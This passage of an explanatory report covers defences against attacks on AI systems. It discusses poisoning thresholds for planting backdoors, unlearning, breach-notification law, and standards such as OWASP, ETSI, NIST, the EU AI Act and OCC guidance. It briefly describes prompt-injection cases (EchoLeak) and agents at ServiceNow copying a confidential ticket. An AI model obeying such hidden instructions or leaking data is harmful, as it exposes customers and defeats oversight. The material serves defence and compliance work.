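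A partial clean-up could fail to prevent the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the supplier removed half of them, the remaining 250 would still be enough to create the backdoor, but removing 80% would leave only 100, which would be too few.

Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for cases where engineers have identified only some of the poisoned data. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. A company that uses such a method still has to test whether the harmful behaviour has gone, which is difficult if it never found the trigger.

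### When nobody has to be told

American breach-notification laws generally apply when someone acquires certain personal information without permission, such as Social Security numbers, account credentials or health records. The Legal 500 points out that poisoning a model may involve none of this. In the prepaid-card attack, the attacker makes ordinary payments from his own accounts and never sees another customer's data. The lender could lose a large sum in this attack, or wrongly refuse hundreds of people in a similar one, without having a breach to report under those laws.

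An attack like EchoLeak is different because it takes data out of the company. If someone used a hidden instruction to steal customers' account details, the usual notification rules could apply even though the thief never broke into a database.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a breach more broadly, to include the unlawful alteration of personal data. An intruder who changed the fraud labels on real customers' records might cause a reportable breach in Europe. Planting the 1,000 payments probably would not, since it alters nobody's existing record.

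Other duties may still apply, including those to financial regulators, and The Legal 500 advises companies to identify them before an incident. The lender will also need good logs to decide whom to notify. If an agent may have exposed customer files but the log doesn't show which ones it read, the lender must either warn many people whose data may be safe or risk missing someone whose data was exposed.

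## Standards, law and what companies do in practice

A lender that discovers a poisoned payment model may not have to report it under breach laws, but it can consult many documents on preventing another attack. Some only list attacks. Others set requirements, a few of which are precise enough for an auditor to check.

### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS as checklists

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of ten risks. In its 2025 list for language-model applications, prompt injection comes first, supply-chain weaknesses third, and data and model poisoning fourth. A separate list for agents, from December 2025, starts with hijacking an agent's goal and includes poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by what the attacker wants at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and describes real cases, including the Shanghai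 face-check fraud.

Both also suggest defences, but neither sets requirements, so a company can't pass or fail an audit against them. They work better as checklists. One OWASP entry covers weaknesses in the vectors that document search relies on. If the lender's engineers worked through it, they would have to check who can add files to the index and would find that outside brokers can.

A company that used only one catalogue would miss some of its risks. Huwyler points out that OWASP's language-model list covers no other kinds of model, so it would leave out the lender's fraud model. ATLAS concentrates on malicious attacks and mostly leaves out accidental failures such as drift. Huwyler also objects that neither catalogue helps a company estimate the likely financial loss from an attack. The objection is fair, although he was proposing a rival classification meant to do this. A head of compliance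 who can fund only one project can't tell from OWASP's ranking whether poisoning or prompt injection would cost her company more.

### What the ETSI standard requires

The European standards organisation ETSI sets requirements for AI security in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). Companies can choose whether to follow them, unless a contract or a law obliges them to. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards.

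The standard has 13 principles, covering a system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Document how the developer got it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record each item's source, such as a web address, and the date |
| Model files | Publish hashes of components supplied to others | |
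| Prompts | Keep an audit trail of how the system's models, datasets and prompts are managed | Log each change to system prompts and other settings |
| Permissions | Give the system only the access it needs, and assess the risk | |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the records for signs of poisoning, drift or a breach |
| Recovery | Write and test a recovery plan | Make sure a known good version can be restored |
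| Testing | Test security before release and before deployment | Use independent testers |

A company could meet the logging requirement with records that nobody reads. But ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so it wants records of each data source that they can check when someone reports an attack.

Other requirements are hard to audit. Anyone can check in minutes whether a supplier has published hashes, but ETSI also requires companies to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, and it sets no threshold for passing. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out most language models, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested. ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite any controls. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms.

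Under the rules on suppliers, a company that deploys a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the paperwork with the system's users. The supplier of the lender's document assistant won't describe its training data, so the lender would have to write such a justification and show it to its own staff. Staff would then know that the lender, like them, doesn't know what data the model was trained on.

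### NIST's unfinished profiles

NIST is working on two sets of guidance for American organisations. One, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to the consultancy KPMG, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these concerns manipulation of a company's own models.

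NIST collected comments on the draft at a workshop in January 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarise the workshop in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. In a roadmap presented in May, NIST (2026) still planned an initial public draft, another workshop and possibly a second draft before the final version.

In the other project, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI. It plans separate "overlays", or tailored selections of controls, for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The first three would suit the lender's three systems. But the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive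 order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", but the project still covers the same systems.

### Which documents an auditor can use

A company that wants a certificate is more likely to choose ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Saeri and colleagues, the company must list every control in the standard and give a written reason for including or excluding each one. It must also assess its risks but, according to Huwyler, can choose the method. An auditor could therefore confirm that the lender had considered poisoning and chosen its controls, but still not know whether the fraud model had been poisoned.

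| Document | What it contains | Can an auditor check a company against it? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists | Ranked risks and suggested defences | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks, cases and suggested defences | No |
| NIST's AI profile | Voluntary outcomes, still in draft | Not formally, but a company can use it to look for gaps |
| NIST's overlays | Security controls, mostly unwritten | Not yet |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requirements and recommendations | Yes, though some requirements have no clear test |
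| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for a management process | Yes |

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law, and its Article 15 deals directly with manipulation. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Software used to screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness is normally high-risk.

Such a system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

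- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which use inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers have to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

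The article doesn't name prompt injection, though an email that deceives a résumé-screening agent could arguably count as an input designed to make the model err. The general duty to resist third parties also fits a fraud ring better than an employee who quietly changes a threshold.

Article 15 contains no numerical limits, and the word "appropriate" leaves much for technical standards and regulators to define. The ETSI standard explains how its roles correspond to those in the Act, but it does not state that conforming to the standard satisfies Article 15.

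### Who is bound, and from when

Article 15 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses someone else's high-risk system is a deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months, about as long as the average breach in IBM's study went unnoticed.

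A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the lender did business in the EU and built its own model to judge creditworthiness, it would be both provider and deployer, and Article 15 would apply to it directly. If it bought the model, the seller would have to comply with Article 15. But the lender's existing fraud model would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring. The document assistant and the support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk either. Article 15, the Act's clearest rule against data poisoning, would then not cover the prepaid-card attack.

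Even providers of high-risk systems have time to prepare, because a 2026 amending law known as the Omnibus postponed their duties. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The lender's supplier may face some duties sooner. According to Saeri and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

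### Guidance for banks, but few binding rules

American banks have managed the risks of their models for much longer. From 2011, examiners used joint guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve. In April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new guidance, which covers testing, validation, monitoring and the checking of vendors' models.

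The guidance does not bind banks, and the agencies say that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG notes that examiners can still criticise poor risk management when it is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. If the lender were a bank, its 800-tree fraud model would fall under the guidance's definition of a model, but the support agent, which can pay out money after reading a stranger's email, would not be covered.

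The OCC addressed that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that examiners may look at whether a bank restricts an AI system's permissions, can suspend it, and keeps enough records to reconstruct the system's significant actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the framework identifies prompt injection as a risk. The framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough, since a supplier's update or a new prompt can change how it behaves.

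The OCC bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and messages an agent sends to customers on its own initiative in the second. Examiners may also pay closer attention to systems that release fraud holds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Raising the threshold on such a system would let fraudulent payments through without anyone breaking into an account.

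This framework creates no new requirements either, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But existing duties still apply. If an assistant gives a customer the wrong fee, for example, the bank may be responsible under consumer-protection law whether the error came from a planted document, an outdated policy or the model itself.

Examiners can influence a bank without a binding rule, because the bank has to answer their questions. *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June Reuters report carried by CNA, cites unnamed sources who said examiners were asking about "kill switches" and whether AI tools could reach data beyond their authorised limits. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability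 fears mount, sources say* (2026). The sources described what regulators asked, so these reports don't show how many banks had good answers.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, collected 539 documents published by 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each. The sample consisted of the top 100 companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. A language model sorted passages by whether they acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and a human reviewer made the final decision for each company.

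Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The average company in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 of the 24 risks, compared with an estimated 1.1 in the top 1,000.

One of the 24 categories covers weaknesses that let someone break into an AI system or manipulate it. Only 15% of the top 100 acknowledged this risk, and the estimate for the top 1,000 is 2.4%.

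The second figure depends on a single company. Each of the 100 randomly chosen companies represents nine, so if x of them acknowledged the risk, the estimate is

(15 + 9x) / 1,000 = 2.4%, so x = 1.

The confidence interval runs from 1.5% to 6.4%. Even at the top of that range, more than nine in ten of these companies did not mention that someone might attack their AI.

Companies were more willing to discuss attackers who use AI than attacks on their own AI. Of the top 100, 35% acknowledged the risk of AI being used for weapons and cyberattacks, and 29% acknowledged AI-assisted fraud and scams. The risk they acknowledged most often was discrimination, at 41%. Attacks on a company's own AI may be harder to admit because they raise questions about its products, but Saeri and colleagues argue that a company can name the risk without describing its defences.

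The researchers compared these results with the views of 272 AI risk experts. Companies in sectors that the experts judged more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it, but companies with more responsibility for a risk were not. The experts rated deployers' responsibility for AI security weaknesses at 4.3 out of 5, yet only 16% of the deployers in the top 100 acknowledged those weaknesses. The number of companies that mentioned a risk was also not clearly linked to how severe the experts expected it to be.

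The study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes the public record only as it stood in early 2026, and only 16 companies replied when the researchers asked them to check the documents. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders were among the companies in the sample. The researchers say no funder influenced the results.

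### Disclosure and the controls in use

A company may do more or less about AI risk than its public disclosures suggest. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported taking some action on AI risk. Only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported taking action without naming one. Few companies gave enough detail for the researchers to match an action to a risk.

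Compulsory disclosure might still change what companies do. The study cites research showing that British listed companies cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, after they had to start reporting them. But a company can measure its emissions, whereas it may not know that someone has poisoned its models.

The evidence on which controls companies actually use is weaker. In the IBM-sponsored breach study, most organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, but the study can't show how common such controls are among companies that had no breach, or whether lacking them caused the breaches. Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that companies often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place. His claim is plausible, but it is one person's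 impression, and firms like his sell advice on the subject.

### Whether AI needs controls of its own

Some security specialists think companies should fix their passwords and permissions before they buy security tools designed for AI. The cases with confirmed victims mostly support this view. Attackers used stolen credentials against LiteLLM and Cline, and too many people at Two Sigma could change live models. Better access control would have prevented much of this damage, and companies have known how to do this for decades.

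But those cases are a biased sample, because a stolen password is easier to trace than a poisoned model. Other attacks needed no unauthorised access. EchoLeak began with an ordinary email, and ServiceNow's access rules worked as written while its agents copied a confidential ticket. The OCC also acknowledges that controls for older technology may not adequately address the risks of generative and agentic AI, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

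For agents, the two views lead to much the same work, because limiting what a deceived agent can reach is a form of access control. But the lender also needs rules that depend on whose email the agent has just read, and few companies had reason to write such rules before they used language models.

The lender should probably start by limiting its agents' access, which is cheap and reduces the damage from a stolen password or a hidden instruction. The payment model needs controls on its training data instead, because access limits would not stop the prepaid-card attacker, who is a customer making payments he is entitled to make.
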